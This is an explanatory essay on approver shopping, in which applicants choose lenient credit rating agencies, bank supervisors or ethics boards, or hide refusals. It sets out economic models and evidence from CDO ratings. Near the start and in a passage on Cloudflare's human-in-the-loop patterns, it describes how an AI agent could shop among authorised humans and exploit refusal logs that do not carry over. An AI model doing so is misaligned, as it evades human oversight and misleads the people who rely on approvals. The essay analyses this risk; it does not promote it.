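# Approver shopping: how applicants pick lenient rating agencies, regulators and ethics boards, and what it means for AI agents

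## What approver shopping is and where it can happen

Approver shopping means choosing the person or body most likely to say yes when several could give a required approval, or asking one after another until one agrees. Critics have accused bond issuers of doing this with credit rating agencies, banks with regulators, and sponsors of medical research with ethics boards. An AI agent could do the same when it needs a human's permission and can choose which human to ask.

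In 2008 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, made up a device to help women heal after surgery and a company to sell it. They sent a plan for testing the device on people to three institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve research on human subjects in the United States before it starts. One board approved the plan unanimously, and its minutes show that members thought it "probably very safe". An employee of another board called it "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The GAO was testing the boards, not shopping among them, and it withdrew the plan from the two that had rejected it. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that a real company could have begun testing with the single approval. Such a company could also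 have kept quiet about the two refusals.

An approver is a person or body whose approval an applicant must have before going ahead, or whose approval others treat as sufficient for going ahead. Leniency is an approver's tendency to approve cases that other approvers, given the same facts, would refuse. Approver shopping means using a choice among approvers to get an approval that an approver chosen without regard to leniency, for example by lot, would be less likely to give. Even when the project is sound, the people who rely on a shopped approval, such as the patients in a study, mistake it for an ordinary approver's judgement.

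### Three forms

An applicant who chooses in advance goes straight to the approver with a reputation for leniency. *Shopping for Bank Regulators* (Mullin, 2019) describes how Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender, switched federal bank supervisors in 2007, moving to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which by some accounts was attracting institutions with lax oversight. If leniency was the attraction, no supervisor had to refuse Countrywide anything before it moved.

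Applicants who ask one approver at a time and stop at the first yes do receive refusals along the way. In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department reported hearing of "a few situations" in which sponsors or researchers, unhappy with one ethics board's review, had switched to another board that knew nothing of the first. In its 2002 notice *Institutional Review Boards*, the Food and Drug Administration repeated the passage and asked the public how common such "IRB shopping" was.

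With selective disclosure, the applicant collects several verdicts and shows only the best. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) uses "shopping" in this sense, for an issuer who sees more than one credit rating and publishes the most favourable. Suppose one agency privately indicates AAA, the top grade, and another AA. The issuer publishes the AAA, and investors see an honest grade but do not learn that another agency disagreed. The forms of shopping can overlap. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, the issuer looks at the first rating before deciding whether to get another.

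### Practices that resemble it

Asking a second approver is not improper in itself. A patient who asks another surgeon whether an operation is wise may change her mind if the answer is no, whereas a shopper has already decided and ignores any answer that doesn't support the decision. The FDA noted that the inspector general had never called it improper to challenge a board's refusal or to seek another board's review. Her office was worried about a second board not knowing of the first board's concerns.

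Approver shopping differs from an appeal, which goes to a body that has authority over the original decision and ordinarily sees it. A shopper goes to an approver of equal standing, who can say yes without overruling anyone.

Applicants also choose approvers for speed, price or expertise. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a study of independent boards, which belong to no research institution, gives several such reasons. These boards reported reaching an initial decision in about 11 days on average, against about 37 at the academic medical centres that the inspectors visited, partly because they pay their members to be available. They can also review a trial once on behalf of many sites. When Congress discussed the GAO's test, Representative Stupak asked whether researchers were shopping for boards or choosing them for quick and cheap approval, according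 to Medical Device Daily. These motives are different but hard to distinguish in practice, since a review may be quick because the reviewers skip things. The GAO's investigators picked their three boards for light initial paperwork, and an applicant who chooses that way may be selecting for leniency without meaning to.

Catering is when an approver lowers its own standard to attract or keep applicants. Shopping can succeed even if every approver is honest and none changes its standard, as long as their verdicts differ. The two reinforce each other, because an approver that loses applicants to a more lenient competitor has a reason to lower its standard. They also call for different remedies. A rule that forces issuers to publish every rating they receive would stop selective disclosure, but it wouldn't stop an agency from inflating its grades to win business. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*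 (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) compares the two explanations for one class of complex securities.

### When the motive does not show

In 2002 Robert Nelson, who chaired the ethics committees at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, told the FDA that his board had recently rejected two studies. One of them was now running at other institutions, and Nelson had no assurance that the boards there knew of his board's concerns. IRB Advisor's *Under scrutiny* reports that he gave this as a reason to think IRB shopping was a significant problem. But the same facts would fit a sponsor who honestly believed the Philadelphia board had made a mistake, or one who had always planned to use several hospitals and lost one of them.

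The FDA acknowledged that a first review may not be well-founded, and that a second board that learns of it could issue a "defensive" rejection of a satisfactory proposal. So even an applicant who hides the first refusal may have a good reason, though hiding it makes it harder for the second board to judge whether the first board's objections were valid.

The definition helps a little. If nine in ten boards would approve a study and the researcher first asked the one that refused, she has not shopped by going elsewhere, because she gets only what an ordinary board would have given her. If nine in ten would refuse it and she keeps asking until one approves, she has shopped, even if she sincerely thinks the others are wrong. But an outsider who sees one refusal and one approval cannot tell which board's decision was unusual.

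The same puzzle arises when banks change supervisors. Fifth Third Bank moved from state to national supervision in 2019 and gave efficiency as its reason, since it operated across many states. Colonial Bank of Alabama moved from national to state supervision in June 2008, while its national supervisor was preparing to downgrade it and drafting an order against it. Colonial's move is suspicious because of its timing.

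### Four conditions

Approver shopping is possible when approval from any one of several approvers is enough, the approvers may decide differently, the applicant chooses which one to ask, and a refusal from one does not carry over to the next.

A lenient approver is of no special use to an applicant who needs every approver's consent. Under American rules on medical devices, an ethics board's approval is enough to start a trial of a device without significant risk, but the sponsor of a significant-risk device must also apply to the FDA and can't choose another agency instead.

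Approvers can differ in two ways. Some are consistently more lenient than others, and an applicant choosing in advance has to know which ones. Approvers can also disagree unpredictably from case to case, which is enough for asking in turn and selective disclosure to work. Skreta and Veldkamp quote a securities analyst, Mark Adelson, who told Congress that with complex securities "reasonable professionals starting with the same facts can reasonably reach different conclusions".

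An office can prevent all three forms of approver shopping by assigning approvers at random or in rotation, so that applicants cannot choose their own. This works only if a disappointed applicant cannot withdraw and reapply to get a different approver.

The HHS Office of Inspector General described how a sponsor whose plan one board had faulted could contract with another board without mentioning the criticism. The FDA's 2002 notice suggested requiring disclosure of earlier reviews, but the agency dropped the idea in 2006. A stronger arrangement is the binding refusal, which prevents every other approver from considering the request unless the request changes or a named appeal body reopens it. This would stop applicants from asking one approver after another, but not from choosing a lenient approver in advance, because applicants who do that are never refused.

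### How the approvals work

**Credit ratings.** A company or bank can borrow from investors by issuing a bond, and a credit rating agency grades how likely the investors are to be repaid. According to the U.S. Senate (2006), analysts at the largest agencies usually review the issuer's financial statements and draft a preliminary rating, visit its management, and write a short report explaining the grade. A rating often works as an approval, because regulations bar some investors from buying anything rated below a set threshold.

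The issuer typically pays the rating agency, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes, and many see this as a conflict of interest. Until the early 1970s, investors paid. The usual explanation for the change is that photocopiers made it easy to pass ratings on to people who had not bought them. For structured products, which are securities built from pools of loans, the issuer first proposes a structure to an agency and asks for a shadow rating, a private indication of the grade it would get. The rating becomes public only if the issuer pays the agency to make it official. An issuer who dislikes the rating can change the product or try another agency.

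**Bank charters.** A US bank's charter, or licence, largely determines who supervises it. Most banks can apply for a charter from either the federal government or a state where they operate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) alone supervises banks with a national charter. For a state-chartered bank, the state regulator and a federal one generally take turns examining it. The federal regulator is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation if it has not. A bank can therefore change supervisor by changing its charter or its Federal Reserve membership, although rules adopted since the 2008 crisis restrict the move for banks in serious trouble.

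Approval is ongoing for banks, because examiners return to give each one a supervisory rating, a confidential grade for its soundness. A poor grade can bring higher fees, more frequent examinations and delays to expansion plans. Mullin explains that the OCC and most state regulators are funded largely by fees from the banks they supervise, so they lose income when a bank leaves.

**Ethics boards.** An institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members of varied backgrounds. Before a study starts, the researcher sends the board a detailed plan, called a protocol. The members check whether the study minimizes risks, tells participants enough to decide whether to take part, and selects them fairly. They can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it. If a study poses more than minimal risk, a majority of the members, including at least one non-scientist, must meet to review it,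 and the board must review it again at least once a year while it runs. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) sets out these rules.

Most ethics boards are part of universities, and others are part of hospitals, companies or government agencies. When a study uses an independent board, the sponsor, most often a drug or device manufacturer, hires the board and pays for the review. Sponsors have wide discretion over which board to use when the research has no federal funding. Independent boards handled 25 percent of the investigational drug research in the FDA's data in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021.

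An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as making a payment or deleting files, as well as producing text. Its developer can mark certain actions as needing a person's consent. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives examples. In one, the model writes code that calls a marked action, and the software records the action and its details, then pauses until somebody approves it. In another, an expense claim joins an on-screen list of pending approvals, where a person can approve or reject it. If nobody responds, the software sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the claim to a manager after 24.

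Whether an agent can shop depends on details of this kind. The expense request is not addressed to a particular person, so the agent does not pick its approver. An operator could instead give the agent a list of authorised humans, people whose approval the operator has declared sufficient for a given action, and let it choose which of them to message. The developer also decides how to handle refusals. Cloudflare's sample log records each decision under the identifier of a single request, so a new request for the same expense would not show earlier decisions unless the developer added a check. For sensitive actions, the guide offers a version that requires several approvals, each from a different person. The sample also includes a place to store rejections, but the function that counts approvals does not check it.

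## Models of how choice among approvers biases approval

### Asking in turn

Suppose each approver wrongly passes one in ten bad cases, where a bad case is one that an approver who knew all the facts would refuse. An applicant with a bad case and only one approver to ask has a 10 percent chance of success. Asking several approvers raises that chance if their mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more or less likely. If p is the chance that any one approver wrongly says yes, the chance that all n refuse is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one yes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1, the chance of at least one yes is 27 percent for three approvers, 41 percent for five and 65 percent for ten, even though each approver still refuses nine in ten bad cases.

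Asking again also helps good applications that an approver wrongly refused. Suppose 20 of 100 applications are bad, and each approver wrongly refuses one in ten good applications and wrongly approves one in ten bad ones. If every applicant asks once, on average 8 good applications fail and 2 bad ones succeed. If every refused applicant asks a second approver, those numbers become 0.8 and 3.8, and with a third approver they become 0.08 and 5.4. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, two asks are better than one, but every ask after the second does more harm than good. If a wrongful approval is more than four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, even the second ask does more harm than good.

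A refusal is also evidence that an application is bad, and a later approver lacks that evidence if the applicant doesn't disclose the refusal. In the same example, the first two approvers would both refuse about 17 of the 100 applications, and 16 of those would be bad. A third approver that doesn't know about the refusals will assume that each of these applications has a one in five chance of being bad, when the true chance is about 95 percent. Even though the third approver catches nine in ten bad applications, more than two-thirds of the ones it approves from this group are bad. For this reason, it mattered to the health department's inspector general whether a second ethics board knew of the first board's concerns.

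Applicants gain a further advantage when approvers differ in leniency. Suppose nine approvers wrongly pass 5 percent of bad cases and a tenth passes 55 percent, which keeps the average at 10 percent. An office that assigned approvers at random would pass 10 percent of bad cases. An applicant with a bad case who knows which approver is lenient has a 55 percent chance of approval with a single request, and so usually gets no refusals. Asking all ten in turn would raise the chance to 72 percent.

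### When approvers make the same mistakes

An applicant gains nothing from a second approver who always agrees with the first. The table shows the chance that a bad case gets through when each approver wrongly passes 10 percent of bad cases. If the approvers' mistakes are perfectly correlated, they all pass the same bad cases, so the chance stays at 10 percent however many approvers the applicant tries. In the middle column, the approvers all share one verdict in half of the cases and judge independently in the rest.

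| Approvers asked | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |

Approvers are likely to make correlated mistakes when they share training, rules or documents. If a sponsor leaves a dangerous side effect out of its protocol, every ethics board that reads the protocol may miss it. Mistakes are closer to independent when the verdict depends on individual judgement or on which member happens to notice a problem.

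Correlation has the opposite effect when the applicant needs every approver's consent. If three approvers each wrongly pass one bad case in ten, all three will pass the same bad case one time in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if their mistakes are perfectly correlated. So recruiting approvers with different backgrounds makes the check much stronger if an organisation requires all their signatures, but much weaker if it accepts any one of them.

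### The best of several scores

Some approvers give a score rather than a yes or no, and an applicant who collects several scores can show only the highest. Suppose two agencies score the same bond, and each score equals the bond's true quality plus a normally distributed error that averages zero, so neither agency is biased. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Since that average is unbiased, the higher score overstates quality, on average, by half the expected gap. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the expected overstatement is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

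The bias grows with the number of scores, though by less each time. The best of three overstates quality by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the best of five by 1.16 and the best of ten by 1.54. The bias also grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best of two scores is 2.8 points too high on average if the standard deviation is 5 points, and 5.6 points too high if it is 10. Correlated errors reduce the bias because they bring the scores closer together. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of two is 0.40 standard deviations too high on average, and at a correlation of 1 the bias disappears.

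A pass mark turns each score back into a yes or no. A bond whose true quality lies one standard deviation below the mark has a 16 percent chance of passing on one score, 29 percent on the better of two and 40 percent on the best of three. These figures come from the earlier formula with p at about 0.16.

### Honest agencies and complex assets

Skreta and Veldkamp modeled this selection effect to find out whether ratings could become inflated even when every agency was honest. In their model, an issuer has a fixed quantity of an asset to sell, and investors do not know what it will pay. Two agencies can each produce an unbiased estimate of that payoff. They define complexity as the noise in those estimates, so ratings vary more for a complex asset, even if it is no riskier than a simple one.

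After buying one or two shadow ratings, the issuer decides which to publish, paying a further fee for each, and investors then bid for the asset in an auction. The price depends on the payoff investors expect and a deduction for their uncertainty about it. Publishing a rating always reduces that uncertainty, which raises the price, but publishing a low rating also reduces the expected payoff, which gives the issuer a reason to hide it.

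Once the issuer has two shadow ratings, it uses two cut-offs to decide what to publish. If the higher rating is below the first cut-off, the issuer publishes neither. Otherwise it publishes the higher rating, and also the lower one if the two are close enough. The first cut-off can be below what investors initially expected, because they will pay something to reduce their uncertainty.

For example, suppose investors expect a payoff of 10 with a variance of 0.5, and the ratings have an error variance of 1. With 2.5 units for sale, a risk aversion of 1 and no interest, the model's price for the unrated asset is 8.75. If the two ratings are 10.2 and 9.8, publishing only the higher gives a price of 9.23 and publishing both gives 9.38, so the issuer publishes both unless the extra fee is too high. If the ratings are 11 and 9, publishing both still gives 9.38 but publishing only the higher gives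 9.50, so the issuer hides the lower rating and investors overpay.

In Skreta and Veldkamp's analysis, disclosure does not rise or fall steadily with an asset's complexity. When an asset is very simple, its two ratings are almost identical, so the second gives investors almost no new information and isn't worth the fee to publish. The issuer publishes one, which does little harm because the hidden rating is nearly the same. When an asset is extremely complex, ratings are so noisy that investors largely ignore them, and again a second isn't worth publishing. Only for some values of the fees and risks is there a range between these extremes in which an issuer with two typical ratings publishes both. The paper's introduction gives a simpler account, in which issuers of simple assets publish every rating and shopping begins once assets become complex enough.

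The number of shadow ratings that issuers buy also rises and then falls as assets become more complex. At first, greater complexity makes a second rating worth buying, because it may turn out much better than the first. Eventually ratings carry so little information that issuers stop buying them. In the model's numerical example, the average upward bias in published ratings grows with complexity through most of the range, then falls to zero at the point where issuers stop buying ratings.

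Issuers that can choose which ratings to publish may also design assets to be complex. Ratings of complex assets are noisier, so the best rating an issuer obtains is likely to be higher. The noise also leaves investors more uncertain, which lowers the price, but the gain from a higher rating can outweigh this loss. If issuers had to publish every rating they obtained, they would prefer simple assets.

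Adding agencies makes the bias worse or leaves it unchanged. An issuer who publishes only the best rating has more ratings to choose from, and competition may make shadow ratings cheaper, so issuers collect more of them. The bias stays the same if issuers would not buy the extra ratings. This contradicts the usual expectation that competition improves quality. Competition between agencies could still reduce fees or errors, but it would not stop issuers from selecting which rating to publish.

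The model does not depend on perfectly honest agencies. In an appendix, Skreta and Veldkamp let an agency exaggerate, with damage to its reputation that grows with the square of the distance between its rating and the truth. An agency earns its fee only if its rating is the highest, so it has a reason to inflate it. The bias from issuers picking the highest rating then adds to the bias from agencies inflating ratings to win business. Skreta and Veldkamp keep the agencies honest in the main model to show that bias could survive even if regulators removed every conflict of interest inside the agencies.

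### Whether investors allow for selection

All of this assumes that investors take a published rating at face value. Skreta and Veldkamp state this assumption and note that without it, investors could subtract the expected bias from the rating. In a footnote, they add that they would expect fully sophisticated investors to force issuers to disclose every rating.

The reasoning behind the footnote is called unraveling. If investors know that an issuer has two ratings but see only one, they will assume that the hidden rating is poor. An issuer whose hidden rating is merely mediocre therefore does better to publish it. Once the mediocre ratings are public, those still hidden are worse on average, so investors think even less of them, and the issuers with the best of these have the same reason to publish. This continues until only the worst ratings stay hidden, and issuers gain nothing by hiding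 them.

Skreta and Veldkamp defend their assumption by pointing out that investors had years of experience with simple bonds, whose ratings had been reliable. If assets became more complex and investors did not notice, they would have kept trusting ratings until enough complex assets had failed. This is plausible for a new kind of security, but the inflation would then be temporary. Skreta and Veldkamp themselves concluded in slides from November 2008 that if investors had learned to correct for shopping, full disclosure would follow and no policy change would be needed.

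The defence also doesn't fit the model well, because the investors in the model know how noisy the ratings are and so ignore the ratings of extremely complex assets. Their only mistake is not seeing that the issuer has selected the ratings. Investors who had missed the rise in complexity would give noisy ratings too much weight, and would probably overpay by more than the model implies.

There is some evidence against the assumption for ordinary corporate bonds. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, finds signs of shopping, strongest for complex bonds, as the model predicts. But he also finds that investors demand higher yields on the bonds with inflated ratings. If investors allow for selection, the footnote's argument seems to imply that shopping should have disappeared, but in Kronlund's data it had not.

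### When nobody can see who was asked

Unraveling works only if investors know that a second rating exists. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) presents a model in which investors lack that knowledge but everyone is rational. An issuer does not know whether its project is good or bad. Two honest agencies can each rate the project high or low, with some chance of error. The average project is not worth its cost, so the issuer can sell its project only with a high rating.

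If investors can see which agencies an issuer has approached, the issuer discloses every rating, as in the unraveling argument, and only worthwhile projects go ahead. Only the contact has to be public, not the rating, because investors will assume the worst about any rating the issuer paid for but did not publish.

When investors cannot see which agencies an issuer has contacted, an issuer with a high first rating can buy a second and hide it if it is low. If the second is also high, the issuer publishes both and gets a better price. Investors who see a single high rating cannot tell whether the issuer stopped at one or is hiding a low one, so they pay a price between what they would pay in each case. At that price, investors break even on average, but an issuer with a hidden low rating profits from selling a bad project.

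Sangiorgi and Spatt illustrate their model with an example in which 40 percent of projects are good and each rating is right 90 percent of the time. A project costs 1 and pays 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. In equilibrium, an issuer with one high rating secretly seeks a second 68 percent of the time. A project with a single published high rating then fails about 29 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent if issuers disclosed every rating. Investors pay about 1.43 for such a project, rather than the 1.71 they would pay if they took the rating at face value. An issuer who is hiding a low rating has a project worth only 0.80, less than it costs, and sells it for 1.43.

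So selection can do harm even when nobody is naive. Investors don't lose money on average, but bad projects get funded, and issuers with good projects and a single rating receive less than their projects are worth. The model also has equilibria that resemble asking in turn, where an issuer tries a second agency only after a low first rating. The agencies won't necessarily end the secrecy. Sangiorgi and Spatt find that an agency can charge more for a rating when issuers can buy it without investors knowing, because issuers value the option to hide it.

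Secret contacts could also explain Kronlund's finding, since investors can then demand a discount without forcing full disclosure. Investors can adjust a price, but their scepticism has much less effect where a rule treats an approval as sufficient. A pension fund that can hold only investment-grade bonds can buy a bond because of its rating, whatever the fund's managers think of that rating. Skreta and Veldkamp note that such rules make shopping more rewarding. The same applies to a study that can start once any one ethics board has approved it. Participants could allow for shopping only if they knew that researchers did it, and even if some declined to take part, the approval would remain valid.

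### Agencies that inflate their ratings

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models rating agencies that can lie to investors. Trusting investors believe whatever rating they see, while sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives. Trusting a rating can be reasonable for fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out, because checking it isn't worth their time.

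An agency privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad, with some chance of error, and proposes a rating. The issuer never buys a bad rating, so when an investment looks bad, the agency earns its fee only by calling it good. If the investment later defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. The agency lies when the fee exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the value of its future business.

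A single agency may inflate its ratings under these conditions, because the issuer can always refuse to buy. Catering can therefore occur without a rival agency, as long as applicants pay only for approval. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and defaults are rarer, and for issuers who bring the agency a lot of business.

When the agencies are honest, Bolton and colleagues find that two are worse than one. Suppose each agency judges a bad investment correctly 80 percent of the time. With one agency the issuer has a 20 percent chance of a good rating. With two it has a 36 percent chance of at least one, and it can publish that rating alone, hiding the extra information from the other agency when it is unfavourable. Trusting investors then buy too much. The issuer may also set a price that only trusting investors will pay, which drives away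 sophisticated investors who should have bought some.

The result requires a large enough share of trusting investors, since issuers cannot profit from shopping if everyone sees through it. It also depends on whether the agencies are honest. Two honest agencies are better than one that inflates, because in this model inflation does more damage than shopping. Competition would therefore be worth having if it made agencies honest, but the paper expresses doubt that it would. In a two-period version, where an agency's reputation is worth what it can earn in the second period, a single agency inflates under the same condition as two competing agencies.

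Agencies in the model would have no reason to inflate ratings if issuers had to pay before the work began, whatever the result. Issuers could still withhold a bad rating unless publication were also compulsory. Bolton and colleagues also consider a rule that makes every issuer buy a rating from both agencies. Neither agency could then win business by exaggerating, and investors would see both ratings. But they warn that an agency paid in advance may become careless. If nobody can observe its effort, it may make none, and issuers would then have no reason to hire it.

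### When a weak applicant prefers a strict approver

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes conditions in which some applicants want a strict approver, unlike the applicants in the models so far. A sponsor, such as a company promoting a technical standard, needs to persuade potential users to adopt its idea. It chooses a certifier, and certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the sponsor and how much they care about quality for users. The working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, reports that sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. It follows that the sponsor of a weaker standard needs a stricter certifier or has to offer users better terms.

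For example, suppose users adopt a standard only if they are at least 60 percent sure that it is good. A lenient and a strict certifier both approve every good standard, but the lenient one also approves 60 percent of bad standards and the strict one 10 percent. One sponsor's standard has a 50 percent chance of being good. After a lenient approval, users put the chance at 62.5 percent and adopt it. This sponsor should choose the lenient certifier, which will approve the standard 80 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the strict one. Another sponsor's standard has only a 20 percent chance of being good. A lenient approval raises that to 29 percent, which is too low for users to adopt it, while a strict approval raises it to 71 percent. This sponsor therefore has to choose the strict certifier, despite the higher risk of rejection.

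Applicants benefit from choosing a stricter certifier only if users know how lenient each certifier is and are free to disregard its approval. Both conditions fail when a rule gives every approval the same force. Researchers with a weak protocol gain nothing from choosing a demanding ethics board if any board's approval lets them begin. Similarly, an issuer that only needs to meet a regulatory threshold has no reason to choose the stricter of two rating agencies that the regulator treats as equal.

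When users do know the certifiers, outside intervention may achieve little. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on the sponsor's choice for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation of attractive ones makes society worse off. Even in their model, which is fairly favorable to shopping, restricting the choice of certifiers helps users in one respect, because a sponsor with fewer options must make more concessions to users than it would like.

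Users may know the certifiers but not which applicants they have rejected. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) gives two reasons why certifiers often keep rejections secret. The first is that applicants want to avoid the stigma of rejection. The second is that secrecy adds to the stigma of approval by a lenient certifier, because observers suspect that the applicant tried a stricter one first, and this gives the stricter certifier more market power. When rejections are secret, an applicant can start with the strictest certifier and work down, as academics do when they submit a rejected paper to a less selective journal.

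### Many actors and no applicant

The same arithmetic applies when nobody is shopping for an approver. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, named the problem. It considers a group of well-meaning people, each of whom could take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous scientific finding. Each person acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm, so one person who is too optimistic is enough for it to go ahead.

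Suppose the action is harmful by one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates of its value. One person deciding alone would go ahead 16 percent of the time. If five people can each act independently, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one does, and with ten people the chance is 82 percent. These people are like approvers who can each say yes alone, except that no applicant has to ask them in turn. Bostrom and his co-authors compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

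They propose that each person give weight to what the others would decide. The group could talk first and pool its reasons, or agree to follow a majority. Someone who cannot consult the others can still reason that if she is the only one inclined to act, she may be wrong. An approver could reason the same way. If applicants often shop, receiving a request is weak evidence that somebody else refused it, and she should be a little stricter than she would be as the only approver.

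However, if every approver becomes stricter to allow for shopping, applicants who do not shop are worse off, because they get only one chance at approval while shoppers get several. Approvers could avoid this by sharing their records of refusals and being stricter only with requests that others had turned down.

### What data could contradict

All the models of selection imply that approvals should be less reliable where approvers disagree more. Ratings should therefore be more inflated for complex securities than for simple ones, at least until they become too noisy to matter. If inflation were just as large where agencies nearly always agree, selection could not explain it. The theory of Bolton and colleagues could still hold, because the agencies in their model can inflate ratings without any disagreement. To tell the two explanations apart, Bolton and colleagues suggest looking at corporate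 bonds. Two agencies rate almost all of these bonds, which leaves little room for shopping, so inflated ratings there would point to catering.

The number of published ratings does not by itself show whether an issuer shopped. Selection implies that securities with one high rating should do worse later than securities with two, and researchers have looked for this in records of downgrades. But the same gap would appear even if no issuer hid a rating, because two independent high ratings are better evidence than one. In the example from Sangiorgi and Spatt, projects with two high ratings fail about 2 percent of the time, and projects with a single rating would fail 14 percent of the time under full disclosure. Selective disclosure accounts only for the further rise to 29 percent. A test for shopping therefore has to show that securities with one rating do worse than the lack of a second rating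 would explain. A second published rating also does not prove that the issuer did not shop, since the issuer may have planned to hide that rating if it was low.

Prices can show whether investors allow for selection. If they do, a security with a single rating should yield more than an equally rated security with two, by enough to cover the extra defaults. If they take ratings at face value, the extra yield should be missing or too small. Kronlund's result suggests that investors in corporate bonds allow for selection. It doesn't show whether investors did so for the mortgage securities of the 2000s, which were newer and harder to judge. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that investors in securities of that kind take ratings at face value.

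The models also differ on where weak applicants go. If users know the certifiers and can ignore them, weak applicants should choose strict ones. Lerner and Tirole's model would be wrong if weak applicants in that setting regularly chose lenient certifiers and users still adopted their products. If a rule accepts every approval equally, weak applicants should gather at the lenient approvers. An even spread would suggest that they do not know which approvers are lenient or are choosing for other reasons, such as speed.

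The most direct test is to assign approvers at random instead of letting applicants choose. The share of bad cases approved should then fall to the average approver's rate, and it should fall furthest where approvers had disagreed most. If it does not fall, either the approvers had been making the same mistakes or applicants had not been using their choice to find leniency.

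## Records of credit ratings before and after 2008

A rating that an issuer obtained in private and then dropped leaves no public record. Researchers can see which agencies rated a bond, but not which ones the issuer approached first. Insiders have described a few cases. Eric Kolchinsky ran the team at Moody's, one of the three largest agencies, that rated securities built from other securities such as mortgage bonds. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government, that he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. According to the testimony that Griffin and colleagues quote, the banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. The public record would have shown those ratings but not Moody's refusal.

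Researchers look for traces that shopping should leave, such as poor later performance or a firm's repeated use of agencies that usually rate it generously. Other causes can leave the same traces, so researchers spend much of their effort ruling them out.

Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issued most of the ratings in these studies. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, AAA, AA, A and BBB are investment grade, and BB and below are high-yield, or "junk". Most grades divide into three steps, called notches, such as A+, A and A−.

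### Mortgage securities with a single rating

By the end of 2008, structured products made up about 35 percent of outstanding US bond debt. In these products, banks sell claims on a pool of loans in slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the top one only after wiping out all those below it, so the top tranche can be fairly safe even when the loans are risky. In a typical deal, 70 to 85 percent of the securities were rated AAA. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a structured product whose pool can consist of bonds or of tranches from earlier deals.

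More than 36,000 tranches rated by Moody's were downgraded in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of those had been rated AAA. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) tested whether shopping had contributed to the downgrades. Their sample was 30,499 tranches held as assets by 534 CDOs dating from 2005 to 2007, and they compared each tranche's ratings at issuance with its ratings in January 2008.

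| Ratings at issue | Tranches | Downgraded by January 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,858 | 12.8% |
| Two | 17,927 | 16.2% |
| Three | 8,187 | 21.8% |

These raw figures are the opposite of what we would expect from shopping, but the three groups contained different kinds of securities. Home-equity securities were the riskiest part of the housing market, and 44 percent of them had three ratings, compared with 11 percent of other residential mortgage securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that complex securities, which are harder to rate correctly, may also have needed at least two ratings.

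The pattern reversed after controlling for the type of security and the year of issue. Tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, and their downgrades were about 1.8 notches deeper than those of tranches with two ratings. Among AAA tranches, those with a single rating were 13.8 points more likely to be downgraded in one version of the analysis. In another version, the estimate was 7.7 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

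This gap does not prove selective disclosure, because honest ratings would also produce one and the analysis does not separate the two causes. Stronger evidence comes from looking at which agency gave the single rating. In 70 percent of cases it was S&P, and those tranches were roughly 8 to 10 points more likely to suffer a downgrade than tranches with a single rating from Moody's or Fitch. (Among AAA tranches alone, the choice of agency made no clear difference.)

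Issuers had a reason to prefer S&P for CDOs of corporate debt. Its model assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated, which made a pool look safer and let more of it be rated AAA. In early 2005, analysts at Wachovia Securities wrote that S&P's dominant share of the market was no surprise given this generous assumption. That December, S&P revised its criteria and put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. Fourteen of those deals had ratings only from S&P, and the securities analyst Mark Adelson thought the lack of a second rating probably reflected shopping. If he was right, issuers mostly chose S&P in advance, because they could judge its leniency from its assumptions.

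Shopping of this kind cannot account for much of the collapse, though. More than 80 percent of the tranches had two or three ratings. Those with a single rating made up only 238 of the 4,938 that were downgraded, or just under 5 percent. If shopping caused the whole 6.1-point gap, it would explain about 113 downgrades, or 2 percent of the total.

That calculation misses two other possibilities. An issuer could have consulted three agencies and published the best two ratings, or threatened to drop one of two agencies so that both became more lenient. In 2004, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, concluded that shopping was not a significant problem for CDOs because most had two ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that such a threat would weaken that argument.

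### An error that the agencies shared

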